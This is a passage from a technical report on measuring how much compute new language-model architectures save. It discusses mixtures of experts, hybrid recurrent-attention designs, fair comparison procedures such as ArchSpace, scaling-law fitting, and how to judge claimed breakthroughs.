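The 0% follows from the assumption that the gain stays constant at 2, which Gundlach and colleagues took from earlier studies. Later evidence suggests that the gain of mixtures of experts over dense transformers also grows with compute. Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models and found that the gain rose with the compute budget. Their fitted law predicts a gain of more than 7 at 10²² operations for a design that uses about 3% of its experts for each token. To test this, they trained a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are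 active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on a trillion tokens. The mixture of experts reached a slightly lower loss with less than a seventh of the compute. Forethought cites another study that estimates an even higher gain, 20 at 10²⁰ operations. The growth against a dense transformer is therefore probably above zero, but it still differs greatly from the growth against an LSTM.

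A developer's lead should be measured against the design its rivals use now. Even a large gain over an LSTM does not show that a company is ahead if its competitors all use transformers. A historian measuring the field's progress since 2012 can reasonably use the LSTM as a baseline, but has to keep it throughout and can't use the resulting growth rate to predict any developer's lead.

### Why separate gains do not multiply

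Compute gains between complete designs multiply, provided they are all measured at the same loss. If design A needs 10 times the compute of design B to reach a given loss, and B needs twice the compute of design C, then A needs 20 times the compute of C. Measuring the gain from each part of a design separately and multiplying the results usually overstates the total gain.

The standard way to measure one component's contribution is an ablation, in which researchers put the older version of that component back into a modern model and measure how much more compute the model then needs. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a small transformer. Restoring an older way of encoding word positions raised the compute needed by a factor of 1.44. An older activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, raised it by 1.17. Moving the normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside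 the network from getting too large or too small, back to its old place raised it by 1.87. Multiplying the separate factors for four components, including these three, gives 3.55, but reverting all four at once raised the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33. Similarly, multiplying the separate gains between the LSTM and the modern transformer predicted a total gain of 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

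The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain. Reading the combined gains from individual training curves instead of fitted laws changes them from 1.33 to 2.7 and from 7.9 to 5.9. All these figures are also for a loss of 5.3, which a transformer reaches with only about 10¹⁵ operations. But the combined gain is well below the product in every case.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this happens because the parts of a design suit one another. They compare it to putting the engine of a Ford Model T into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Someone who tested every old part like this would count some of the same incompatibility against each one, and so overestimate what each new part had added. The benefit of a part can also depend on the design around it. The optimizer Adam reduces the compute needed to train transformers, but the best LSTMs mostly used simpler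 optimizers. Overlap is another likely reason, since two changes that both make training more stable will partly solve the same problem.

The same thing happened when Patel and Han combined better model recipes with better data in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. Recipes alone improved compute efficiency by a factor of 1.24 a year and data alone by 1.51, which would multiply to 1.87. The measured joint improvement was 1.57 a year. Over six years, that compounds to a total gain of about 15 times instead of more than 40.

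This affects the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky about small and large insights. The estimate that 13 small improvements (1.2 times each) equal one large one (10 times) assumed that gains multiply. If gains overlap as much as they did for the components in the LSTM comparison, about 19 small improvements are needed. This is a rough calculation, because nobody knows whether the overlap is similar in other designs, but it means a long list of small published gains adds up to less than it appears to. To measure the combined gain from twenty changes, a developer has to train a model with all twenty.

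### Other measures and what they hide

A better design can save other resources as well as compute, and a developer short of one of them may care more about a measure of that saving.

| Measure | What a developer learns | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-equivalent gain on loss | How much more training compute the old design needs | Chip speed, running costs, and skills that hardly affect average loss |
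| Data efficiency | How much less text the new design needs | The compute spent on each token |
| Inference cost | What the finished model costs to run | What it cost to train |
| Wall-clock time | How long training takes on particular chips | How much of the difference is due to chips and software |
| Usable context length | How much text the model can work with at once | Performance on short texts |
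| Benchmark score | How well the model does on chosen tasks | All other tasks, and how much compute the difference is worth |

A gain in **data efficiency** equals the gain in compute efficiency only if both designs use the same number of operations per token. Olmo 3 and its hybrid nearly did, so Merrill and colleagues could report a 35% reduction in tokens as a 35% reduction in operations. A design that needed 35% fewer tokens but twice as many operations per token would need 30% more operations to train.

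Designs can also rank differently on the two measures. Tian and colleagues estimated the best way to split a compute budget between model size and data for one type of mixture of experts. At 10²² operations, their estimate calls for about 1.8 times as much text as for a dense transformer. A developer with plenty of chips but not enough good text might therefore get less than the full gain.

**Inference cost** is the cost of running the model after training, and it can easily matter more than training cost if millions of people use the model. Much of it comes from memory. When a transformer generates text, each attention layer stores data about earlier tokens to refer back to. By Merrill and colleagues' figures, a full attention layer of an efficient type takes 128 MiB for a text of about 32,000 tokens. The layers that the hybrid replaced covered only about the last 4,000 tokens and took 16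 MiB each. The recurrent layers that replaced them need about 1 MiB each, however long the text is, and the 35% figure doesn't include this saving.

Patel and Han give a similar example. Meta's Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, which reduces how much the model stores for each token, but their study didn't count this as a gain because it measured only training compute. This measure can also hide drawbacks. Tian and colleagues' mixture of experts cut training compute sevenfold, but running it requires keeping 17.5 billion parameters available instead of 6.1 billion. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, are a more extreme case. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to such models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but each answer takes much more compute to produce.

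**Wall-clock time** shows whether a theoretical saving in operations makes training faster on real chips. Merrill and colleagues cite earlier work in which mixtures of experts trained at roughly 50% to 80% of the efficiency of dense models. At that efficiency, a sevenfold saving in operations cuts training time by a factor of 3.5 to 5.6. The smaller saving is the relevant one for a company trying to release a model before its rival. Wall-clock time is a poor basis for comparing designs in general, though, because programmers have spent years making transformers run fast on current chips, and new designs often haven't had the same work.

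**Usable context length** needs its own test because a model can have a low average loss on short texts and still fail to use the information in a long one. RULER is a set of tasks that require a model to find and combine information in long inputs. On inputs of about 64,000 tokens, Olmo 3, a transformer, scored 70.9 and the hybrid scored 85.0, but the two models were adapted to long texts by different methods. With Olmo 3's method, the hybrid scored 76.9, so the design accounts for 6 of the 14 points when the method is the same. The other 8 came with the new method, which Merrill and colleagues think suits hybrids especially well. On inputs of about 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 was 3 points ahead.

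The later stages of training can affect this measure as much as the design does. When Wang and colleagues trained a small hybrid model to handle long texts, changing only the learning rate in that stage raised its RULER score from 51.9 to 57.0.

**Benchmark scores** are closer than loss to what users want, but they are noisier and depend on the choice of tasks. Patel and Han had to use them because they compared different training texts, and a model's loss on any text partly reflects how similar that text is to its training data. At 10¹⁹ operations, a recipe called NeoX scored lower on benchmarks than the older GPT-2 recipe, although it had the lower loss on a held-out text. They suspect noise caused this, and they expect that tests of coding or problem solving would have given very different multipliers. Wang and colleagues trained one small model eleven times with different settings, and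 the run with the lowest loss did not have the highest benchmark score. However, the difference was only a tenth of a point, too small to show a real conflict between the two measures.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combine 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, which makes the result less dependent on any one test. To turn an improvement in that score into a compute multiplier, they have to divide it by the amount that extra compute normally adds to the score. They estimated this amount from three generations of Llama models, and their estimate of yearly progress was 4, 5 or 20 times, depending on which generation they used. They also assumed that gains are the same at every scale, because they didn't have enough data to check, and their score doesn't account for speed or price.

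The improvement in loss is the best starting point for comparing two architectures trained on the same text, because loss changes smoothly and small differences are easier to detect. But treating it as the whole advantage is misleading.

### When no finite multiplier exists

Sometimes the old design can't do what the new one does, however much compute it gets. The best-studied example is state tracking. A text might say that a ball is hidden under one of five cups, then list a long series of swaps. To work out where the ball is after the hundredth swap, a model has to combine that swap with the result of the first 99.

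A transformer passes each token up through a fixed number of layers. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains why this makes it hard to keep track of the cups. Each new arrangement depends on the previous one, so the model has to compute it in a higher layer, and after enough updates it runs out of layers. A recurrent network doesn't have this problem because it carries the arrangement from one token to the next. In the experiments of *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), simple recurrent networks learned a task of this kind with one layer, while transformers with a fixed number of layers did not.

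Two newer recurrent designs, S4 and S6, also failed, so recurrence alone isn't enough. Merrill and colleagues chose a recurrent layer whose update rule has one term twice as large as in the original version, which lets the layer swap two stored values. Most people would hardly call that a new architecture, but the change determines whether the layer can do the task.

Merrill and colleagues also constructed a task that neither older design can handle. The input is a long list of zeros and ones, five variables that each point to a place in the list, and a series of swaps between the variables. After the swaps, the model has to give the digit that the first variable points to. A transformer can look up the digit but can't follow an unlimited number of swaps, while a recurrent network can follow the swaps but has too little memory for an unlimited list. A hybrid can do both. When the researchers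 trained small models of all three kinds, the hybrid stayed accurate as the lists and swap sequences grew longer, and the other two became less accurate.

"However much compute it gets" needs qualifying. The proofs assume a standard conjecture about which problems computers can solve in a fixed number of parallel steps, and they apply to transformers with a fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer can track state if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Doubling the number of swaps then requires roughly a fixed number of extra layers. Developers with more compute usually train deeper models, so for any particular length there may be a transformer that can do the task, and therefore a finite multiplier. There is no finite multiplier if one model must handle every length. A transformer can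 also do the task by writing down the arrangement after each swap, but running it then takes more compute.

The same problem can arise in a more practical form in large training runs, because some of the changes that Patel and Han credit with making such runs possible keep training from breaking down. Such a change might show a gain of 1 in a small test, where the old recipe trains without trouble. At a budget where the old recipe no longer trains at all, the gain can't be calculated, because there is no result from the old recipe to compare with.

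An average can hide these cases. If only one token in ten thousand depends on tracking a long series of changes, a design that gets all of those tokens right will barely lower the loss. The ability also doesn't guarantee better results on related tasks. Evaluating code involves this kind of tracking, but the Olmo hybrid was still worse at code straight after pretraining. A more useful measure is the longest series of changes each design can follow at a stated accuracy when both are trained with the same compute.

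## Running a fair comparison between two designs

A measured gain is reliable only if the researchers trained both designs well, and identical settings don't guarantee that. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues presented ArchSpace, a public platform for architecture experiments that includes a standard comparison procedure and two sets of baseline results. A researcher first posts the proposed change, the reason for it, the baseline and a test plan. After the tests, they submit the code, training logs and failed trials, and reviewers check whether the results support the conclusion. An accepted design can become the baseline for later proposals.

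### Settling the terms

The first step is to state exactly what the change is and which design it modifies. ArchSpace's two baselines are small versions of Qwen3.5, the hybrid, and of OLMo3, a transformer in which three of every four attention layers cover only the last 4,096 tokens. These designs also differ in how they encode word positions, where they apply normalization and how they arrange attention, so a gap between their results reflects the combined effect of all these differences. Measuring the effect of recurrent layers alone requires swapping only those layers, as in the Olmo experiment.

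Even "a hybrid" is too vague a description, because the position of the layers can affect the results. In *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026) trained models of about a billion parameters with one attention layer and twelve layers of Mamba, a recurrent design. The loss was 2.741 with the attention layer in the middle and 2.771 with it at the front, which is worse than a pure transformer (2.750) or pure Mamba (2.758).

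The next step is to use the same training data, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and validation text for both designs. The researchers measure loss on the validation text. Loss is an average per token, so models with different tokenizers have losses in different units. Wang and colleagues require the same data and tokenizer, and they average the loss over eleven kinds of text, including code, scientific papers and Reddit posts, giving each kind equal weight.

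The researchers then have to count operations the same way for both designs. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token leaves out some of attention's operations, and the share it leaves out differs between designs. For ArchSpace's models with about a billion parameters, reading 8,000 tokens at a time, the full count exceeds the rule's estimate by about 19% for OLMo3 and 15% for Qwen3.5. The difference between designs can be larger, as with Bae and colleagues' transformer, which needed about 18% more operations than a Mamba model with nearly the same number of parameters. Wang and colleagues therefore describe a model's size by M, the number of training operations per token, including attention. The total compute, C, is M times the number of training tokens, D.

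### Budgets and model sizes

A gain can change with compute, so the comparison needs several compute budgets. Wang and colleagues use five: 10¹⁸, 3 × 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 3 × 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations. Training one model at each budget takes 1.44 × 10²⁰ operations in total, 69% of them for the largest model, so leaving out the small ones would save little compute and make the curve much harder to fit.

At each budget, the researchers have to decide how to divide the compute between a larger model and more training text. An IsoFLOP sweep finds the best division by training several sizes on the same total compute. These were the lowest losses for Qwen3.5 at 10²⁰ operations:

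| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 202 million | 67.4 billion | 2.902 |
| 407 million | 34.2 billion | 2.783 |
| 736 million | 19.4 billion | 2.729 |
| 1.21 billion | 12.0 billion | 2.713 |
| 1.79 billion | 8.2 billion | 2.723 |

The smallest model trains on plenty of text but has too few parameters to learn enough from it, and the largest uses up the compute budget before it has trained on enough text. OLMo3's best loss at this budget was 2.747, with 1.0 billion parameters, so the gap between the designs was 0.034. Choosing 407 million parameters for Qwen3.5 instead of 1.21 billion would have raised its loss by 0.071, about twice the gap.

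The sweep should extend far enough that results get worse on both sides of the best size. Each design also needs its own sweep. The two ArchSpace baselines happen to do best at similar sizes, but Bae and colleagues found that, on the same budget, Mamba does best with a larger model and less text than a transformer.

### Learning rate, batch size and seeds

The best learning rate and batch size (how much text the model processes before each update) also depend on the design, the model's size and the amount of training text. ArchSpace offers three levels of tuning for a new design. The run counts and compute below follow from its budgets and suggested grids.

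| Level | Taken from the baseline | Searched for the new design | Runs | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Size, tokens, learning rate, batch size | Nothing | 5 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| 2 | Learning rate, batch size | 4 to 6 sizes at each budget | 20 to 30 | 6 to 9 × 10²⁰ |
| 3 | Starting guesses only | Sizes, each with 4 learning rates and 4 batch sizes | 320 to 480 | 0.9 to 1.4 × 10²² |

Level 1 takes little compute, but it favors the baseline because it uses the baseline's settings. If the new design wins anyway, that is fairly good evidence for it, but a loss may only mean that the settings didn't suit it. Level 2 is better for small changes to the baseline, and level 3 for designs that work very differently.

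Level 3 takes less compute if researchers keep the learning rate constant for most of a run and lower it only over the last 20%. Runs that differ only in compute budget can then share the constant part, which saves up to about a quarter of the compute. Formulas that predict the best learning rate help less. Wang and colleagues' predictions differed from the best measured values by an average of 35% for Qwen3.5 and 23% for OLMo3, so they recommend using the predictions only as a starting point for the search.

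Two runs with identical settings but different seeds end with slightly different losses, because the seed is a number that determines the random starting parameters and the order of the text. Wang and colleagues list one result for each combination of settings in their longer runs, and these results suggest how large the variation could be. As the learning rate rose from 0.0008 to 0.001 and then 0.002, the loss went from 2.500 to 2.509 and then 2.496. Chance is a likely reason for the higher loss at 0.001. Near 10²¹ operations, doubling the compute lowers the best loss in these experiments by about 0.07, so a random difference of 0.01 can look like a 10% gain in compute.

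A fair comparison requires repeating each design's chosen setting with several seeds and reporting the average and the spread. Two extra runs at each of the three smallest budgets would add only about a fifth to the compute used in a five-run comparison. The search for settings should also be equally large for both designs. If 16 runs differ only by chance, the best is on average about 1.8 standard deviations better than their mean, so a design with 16 tries tends to beat an equally good design with one.

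### Fitting the law and testing it

The researchers next fit a formula to the lowest loss at each combination of size and budget. In slightly simplified notation, ArchSpace's formula is:

**loss = E + (A·M^(−m) + B·D^(−n))^k**

- **E** is the irreducible loss.
- **M** is the number of training operations per token, which stands for the model's size.
- **D** is the number of training tokens.
- **A** and **B** set how much loss comes from the model being too small and from it having seen too little text.
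- **m** and **n** set how fast those two parts shrink as M and D grow.
- **k** sets how size and text interact.

In an older formula, k = 1, so enlarging the model lowers the loss by the same amount however much text there is. Wang and colleagues found k = 0.51 for Qwen3.5 and 0.40 for OLMo3. With k below 1, enlarging the model lowers the loss more when there is more text. Letting k vary reduced the average error at the fitted points from 0.48% to 0.13% for Qwen3.5, and from 0.62% to 0.11% for OLMo3.

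A second term gives the extra loss from a poor learning rate or batch size. It is zero at the best values, and for a given batch size, doubling the best learning rate adds as much loss as halving it. If the researchers also choose the best M and D for each budget, the formula reduces to an ordinary scaling law in C, with exponent k·m·n/(m + n). They can then use the two designs' laws to calculate the compute-equivalent gain.

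A good fit to past runs doesn't guarantee a good prediction, so the researchers should freeze the formula and use it to predict the loss of a larger run before starting that run. Wang and colleagues did this four times, at up to about ten times the largest budget used to fit the formula.

| Design | Parameters | Operations | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 1.79 billion | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 2.634 | 2.629 | +0.18% |
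| Qwen3.5 | 2.64 billion | 4.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.550 | 2.542 | +0.31% |
| OLMo3 | 1.91 billion | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | 2.605 | 2.613 | −0.30% |
| OLMo3 | 3.36 billion | 9.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.477 | 2.489 | −0.49% |

Even errors below 0.5% are large compared with the difference between these two designs. At 10²⁰ operations, OLMo3 needs 1.2 to 1.3 times as much compute as Qwen3.5 to reach the same loss. At 10²¹, the formulas predict losses of 2.471 for Qwen3.5 and 2.473 for OLMo3, so the gap almost disappears. But in the test runs, Qwen3.5's loss was lower than predicted and OLMo3's was higher. Correcting for both errors brings the gap back to about 0.02, close to the 0.026 that the same formulas give at 10²⁰. Both designs therefore need a large test run, because the formulas alone would suggest that the hybrid's advantage disappears with scale, when it probably doesn't.

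### Longer training and real tasks

Developers often train a smaller model on far more text than would minimize the training cost of reaching a given loss, because smaller models cost less to run. In ArchSpace's second phase, researchers therefore train models with about a billion parameters on 150 billion tokens, followed by 10 billion tokens of long documents. That is 130 to 160 tokens per parameter, compared with 10 to 14 in the longest first-phase runs at that size.

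The first-phase results carried over only partly. The formula's error for the chosen Qwen3.5 run rose to 1.5%, and the best learning rate was 3.6 times the predicted one. The ranking of the eleven runs also changed during the final lowering of the learning rate. The run that had been eighth finished first, and the leader finished last. Researchers who stop early to save money could easily choose the wrong design, so Wang and colleagues compare only finished runs.

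The second phase also tests the models on tasks, including mathematics, question answering and finding information in long texts. Many tasks are too hard to be useful at this size, because a tie between two designs that are both guessing isn't evidence that they are equally good. After the 150 billion tokens, Qwen3.5 scored 25.7% on the science questions of MMLU, where guessing among the four possible answers would score about 25%. It reached 42.3% only after the long-document stage.

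After both stages, Qwen3.5, the hybrid, averaged 46.3 on the main set of tasks and OLMo3 averaged 40.5. The gap doesn't show that the hybrid is the better design, because Wang and colleagues tuned the settings for Qwen3.5 and reused them for OLMo3, which also trained with about 16% less compute. They sensibly don't present the scores as a comparison of the two designs, which would require tuning the settings for each.

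Testing designs on tasks can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in the loss. When Bae and colleagues trained each design with the same compute, Mamba had a lower loss than the transformer (2.736 against 2.750). But after further training on summarizing government reports, Mamba scored 13.1 and the transformer scored 20.6. Their two hybrids scored 19.6 and 20.8. Mamba also had trouble finding a number hidden in a long text, and summarizing a long report may require the same ability.

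### What a comparison costs

The second-phase search for Qwen3.5 took about 1.6 × 10²² operations across eleven pretraining runs and eight long-document runs. Training one model with the chosen recipe took about 1.5 × 10²¹, less than a tenth as much. Adding the most thorough level of the first phase brings the total for testing one new design properly to 2.5 to 3 × 10²² operations. This is about a tenth of the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens, so a large company could do it easily, but most universities would find it difficult.

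Stopping unpromising runs early can save compute. Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning*, train models of many sizes briefly, keep the most promising ones and repeat. Small models learn quickly at first and then level off, so choosing by current loss favors them. Schram and colleagues get better results by predicting how each learning curve will continue. They obtained accurate scaling laws with up to 98.7% less compute than training every model to the end.

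This method is safer for choosing among sizes of one design than for choosing between designs. Bae and colleagues' Mamba model learned more slowly than the transformer at first but caught up by the end of training, so an early comparison might have eliminated it.

### Why one scale is not enough

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google trained more than 100 models of ten designs, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and found that the best design changed with scale. At a given size, another design often beat the ordinary transformer, but the transformer improved the most reliably as the models grew.

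One of the rivals was the Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search. At the smallest size, its loss was 2.45, compared with 2.47 for the ordinary transformer. At the largest size, its loss was 1.55, compared with 1.49 for the ordinary transformer, although it used slightly more operations. The Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation that needs less compute, had a more serious problem, because going from the "base" to the "large" size improved its pretraining score by only 2.7%, compared with 8.4% for the ordinary transformer. A researcher with only small models could have chosen either design and discovered later that it fell behind at larger sizes.

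But a result from a single large model can mislead researchers too, because it can reflect one poor run or a bad choice of settings. Tay and colleagues tested gated linear units, which let one part of a layer control how much of another part's output passes through. These lowered the loss by 0.04 to 0.05 at three middle sizes and made no difference at the largest. Both ArchSpace baselines use a version of these units, so the result at the largest size may be misleading. Tay and colleagues' largest mixture of experts also did worse than one with about an eighth of its parameters, and they warned that they had scaled it up badly.

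They also found that models with the same pretraining loss can differ in usefulness. The largest Funnel Transformer, which shortens its input as it passes through the layers, and the second-largest ordinary transformer both had a pretraining loss of 1.61. After further training on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the Funnel Transformer scored 68.0 and the ordinary transformer scored 78.3.

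Tay and colleagues trained all the models for the same number of steps, with the same optimizer and type of learning-rate schedule, and did not look for the best split between model size and amount of training text at each compute budget. Their study is therefore good evidence that rankings change with scale, but weak evidence about how much compute each design saves.

### Hybrids under the same method

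Bae and colleagues came closer to the full procedure. They compared a transformer with full attention in every layer, one with mostly short-range (sliding-window) attention, pure Mamba, and two hybrids. One hybrid alternates attention layers with Mamba layers. The other consists of Mamba layers and layers that run attention and Mamba side by side. All five models had about a billion parameters.

| Design | Loss after 60 billion tokens | Loss after 4.5 × 10²⁰ operations |
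|---|---|---|
| Transformer, full attention | 2.750 | 2.750 |
| Transformer, mostly short-range attention | 2.741 | 2.724 |
| Mamba | 2.758 | 2.736 |
| Hybrid, alternating layers | 2.735 | 2.716 |
| Hybrid, side by side | 2.728 | 2.709 |

The hybrids won whether the models had the same text or the same compute. Mamba beat the full-attention transformer with the same compute but lost to it with the same text. Both Mamba results are valid, but the same-text result matters more to a developer who is short of text, and the same-compute result to one who is short of chips.

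Based on these losses, the full-attention transformer needs about 1.4 times as much compute as the alternating hybrid to reach the same loss, while the transformer with short-range attention needs only about 1.1 times as much. Much of the hybrid's apparent gain therefore comes from limiting the use of full attention, which many transformers already do.

Bae and colleagues also ran IsoFLOP sweeps with four model sizes, from 100 million to 3 billion parameters, and five compute budgets, from 2 × 10¹⁹ to 4 × 10²⁰ operations. The best losses at the three largest budgets imply a gain of 1.8 to 1.9 for the alternating hybrid over full attention, noticeably more than 1.4. Each size was roughly three times the one before, so the sweeps may have missed the best size for either design. At the largest budget, the hybrid did best at 3 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

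The learning rate is another reason for caution. Bae and colleagues used the same rate for every design of a given size, which may have suited some designs better than others. The results for Mamba also vary between experiments. In the sweeps, the 1-billion-parameter Mamba model was level with the alternating hybrid at 4 × 10²⁰ operations (losses of 2.712 and 2.714), but in the main experiment it was 0.02 behind. One transformer result also looks odd. When the budget doubled from 4 to 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, the 3-billion-parameter transformer's loss fell by only 0.06, while that of the Mamba model of the same size fell by 0.17. Repeating these runs with new seeds would show whether chance was responsible.

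The evidence that hybrids save some compute is still fairly strong, because the Olmo experiment found a gain of about 1.5 on loss and the ArchSpace baselines imply 1.2 to 1.3. The three studies used different hybrids and different transformers, so their figures needn't match. Bae and colleagues tested models only up to 3 billion parameters. They expect the advantage to continue in larger models but list testing this as a next step.

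### The same method in particle physics

The same procedure can be used outside language. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider use transformers to identify which kind of particle started a jet, the spray of particles that a collision throws out. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), where HEP stands for high-energy physics, gives a recipe for comparing such models, tested on a dataset of about 11 billion simulated jets. Its main rule is to fix one resource and then choose the size, shape, amount of data, learning rate and batch size that work best for each design. The resource can be operations, chip time, energy or the number of different jets, and which design wins may depend on the resource the researchers choose.

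The physicists compared training tasks and types of input rather than architectures, but they faced the same problems. One model learned only to classify jets, and another learned four related tasks as well. The extra tasks raised the training time from 73 to 101 microseconds per jet, but the second model still classified jets better for the same number of operations. It also worked best at a larger size and with less data than the first, so comparing the two at the same size would have been unfair.

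Richer inputs also lowered the loss, and the curves for all but the poorest input were nearly parallel. This resembles a scale-invariant gain, although richer inputs probably lower the irreducible loss as well.

They also tuned with less compute by adjusting the starting parameters and update sizes so that the best learning rate hardly depended on the model's width. After correcting for a small remaining effect of depth, they could find good settings on a small model and use them on the others. The search for learning rates, batch sizes and model shapes took 1,395 of the project's 2,938 runs but only about 2% of its 8.6 × 10²¹ operations. If this method works for two rival language designs, tuning both would take far less compute than ArchSpace's most thorough level. Researchers would have to check it separately for each design, because a method that works well for transformers may not work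 for a very different design.

Good tuning also changed the estimate of how model size should grow with compute. An earlier study of the same kind of jet model had found that size should grow only as C^0.10, so ten times the compute calls for a model about 1.3 times as large. With tuned settings and more data, the physicists found an exponent of about 0.5, which makes the model about three times as large. Language researchers similarly revised an early exponent of 0.73 to about 0.5. Later work traced the error to how the early study counted parameters, unsuitable learning-rate schedules in small runs, and uneven tuning.

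*How to scale your HEP ML models* also shows that a fit can fail at either end of the range. With fewer than a few hundred million jets, even a model with about 10,000 parameters was still improving quickly, so those runs were of little use for predicting how larger models would scale. The lowest budget in a comparison has to be above this early stage. To study the high end, the physicists built an artificial problem whose irreducible loss they knew. Through most of the range, the losses followed a straight line on a logarithmic plot and did not show where the improvement would stop. A formula fitted to all the runs put the irreducible loss about 10% too high.

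They therefore recommend fitting the best loss at each budget directly, without assuming a formula for every combination of model size and data. Wang and colleagues do fit such a formula, but their extra exponent k makes it more flexible. Both approaches need the same training runs, so researchers can use both and treat any difference between the results as part of the uncertainty.

### What the procedure cannot reach

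The largest ArchSpace test run used about 10²¹ operations. The Olmo hybrid used roughly 250 times as many, and a run of 10²⁵ operations would use 10,000 times as many. No fitted curve can rule out a change in the advantage between those scales. Training may become unstable, a shortage of good text may begin to matter, or a small error in the exponent may cause a large error in the predicted gain. A developer can reduce the risk by testing at steadily larger budgets and stopping if the advantage shrinks. Only a full-size comparison settles the question, though, and almost nobody can afford to do the full-size run with both designs.

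The procedure also ends before reinforcement learning, so it can't show which design will be better at long reasoning or at working as an agent. A design that needs less compute to generate text can make more attempts at each problem during reinforcement learning, and this advantage doesn't appear in its pretraining loss. In principle, the researchers could give both designs the same post-training and compare them again, but they would then have to tune the post-training for each design too, because the best settings may also differ between them. Even the results of the long-document stage are hard to predict. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 7-billion-parameter models in which results on short texts poorly predicted how well a model would later handle long ones.

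Training both designs on the same data makes the comparison cleaner but rules out some designs. A model that reads raw bytes has no tokenizer, so the researchers would have to compare loss per byte of text. A design whose strength is learning from video or from its own experience can't use that strength on a fixed collection of text.

A design that learns more from repeated text may show no advantage when both models see every passage once, as they usually do in these tests. Even for a single design, the best number of passes can depend on the amount of data. In the physics experiments, a model with 31.5 million parameters did best with 5 passes over 10 million jets, but with 17 passes over a billion. If text is scarce, the researchers need a separate comparison in which they can choose the number of passes for each design.

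Hardware is the hardest of these to hold equal, because training time also depends on the software. In the physics project, compiling the training program let the same model take 1.7 times as many training steps per hour. A new architecture might also need a chip that nobody has built, and its speed on today's chips is a poor guide to its speed on that one. Researchers can report both operations and hours, and estimate how much of the difference better software could remove, but they can't measure the performance of software and chips that don't exist yet.

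## Judging a claimed breakthrough

Most people who read about a new architecture can't train it and the old one themselves to compare them. They have to judge from a paper or company announcement how much of the reported gain is real and how much of it comes from the architecture. These are separate questions, because a gain can be real and have little to do with the architecture.

### How a design gets too much credit

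A poorly tuned baseline makes a new design look better than it is. Near 10²¹ operations, doubling the compute lowered the loss of the ArchSpace models by about 0.07. If a bad learning rate leaves the baseline's loss 0.05 too high, the new design will seem to cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.6, even if it is no better.

Gundlach and colleagues took care to avoid this when they compared LSTMs with transformers. LSTM researchers had usually trained with dropout, which switches off random units to keep the model from memorizing a small dataset. Web text is too plentiful for memorization to be a danger, and the LSTM's loss improved noticeably without dropout. Using the traditional LSTM settings would have made the transformer's gain look larger than it was. A comparison is suspect if the baseline does worse than it did for other researchers, or if the paper doesn't report how many settings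 were tried for each design.

New models also tend to come with several changes at once, such as new data, a new training objective and a new optimizer. Readers can't tell how much of the gain comes from the architecture if a paper lists many differences but gives a single number for the gain, with no experiment that changes only the architecture and keeps the old training recipe.

Speed claims need a different check because the speedup depends on the length of the text. The computation in ordinary attention grows with the square of the length, so a replacement whose computation grows only in proportion to length can show almost any speedup if the text is long enough. An eightfold advantage at 128,000 tokens becomes a 64-fold advantage at a million. The useful number is the length at which the new design starts to be faster, and announcements often omit it.

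A narrow benchmark can make a bad design look like a small improvement. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Fedus, Narang and colleagues, 2021) reports results for transparent attention, which adds extra connections between layers. It scored 26.8 on English-to-German translation, slightly above the ordinary transformer's 26.6, but on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it scored 54 and the ordinary transformer scored 72.

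### Gains that vanish in other people's code

Transparent attention was one of more than 40 changes tested in that study, usually cited as Narang et al. By 2021 researchers had proposed many improvements to the transformer, but hardly anyone used them. The team at Google rebuilt the changes in one codebase, trained models with the same data and settings, mostly at about 223 million parameters, and found that most of the changes made no meaningful difference.

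The changes that did help fell into three groups. Some were small, such as a different activation function. Some used more parameters or ran more slowly, including one that lowered the loss slightly but trained almost 40% slower. The rest had been developed in the same codebase the team was using.

That last group suggests how a gain can vanish. Training code contains many decisions that papers barely mention, such as how to set the starting parameters and how to scale the updates. Inventors adjust a new design until it works with their own code, so it may depend on details that nobody else's code shares. Bugs in the reimplementations could also explain a lost gain, so Fedus and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all six confirmed that the reimplementation was correct.

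The study has been a good guide to what developers would adopt. Gated linear units, a simpler form of normalization and mixtures of experts all did well in it, and all are now common in large models. Mixtures of experts were developed in the same codebase the study used, but their wide adoption since then suggests that this doesn't fully explain their gain.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 mostly newer changes. Their models had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 23 billion tokens. They trained the baseline with three seeds, and its average score on twelve benchmarks had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. They concluded that any claimed gain below about half a point could be due to chance.

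Six changes beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations. But testing 19 useless changes, each with a 5% risk of a false success, gives a 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%, chance of at least one. After Zhao and colleagues corrected for this, two changes remained, with gains of 0.9 and 0.7 points. When they then tried 3 billion parameters with the same settings, one of the two, which moves some of the normalization steps, broke down during training with all three seeds.

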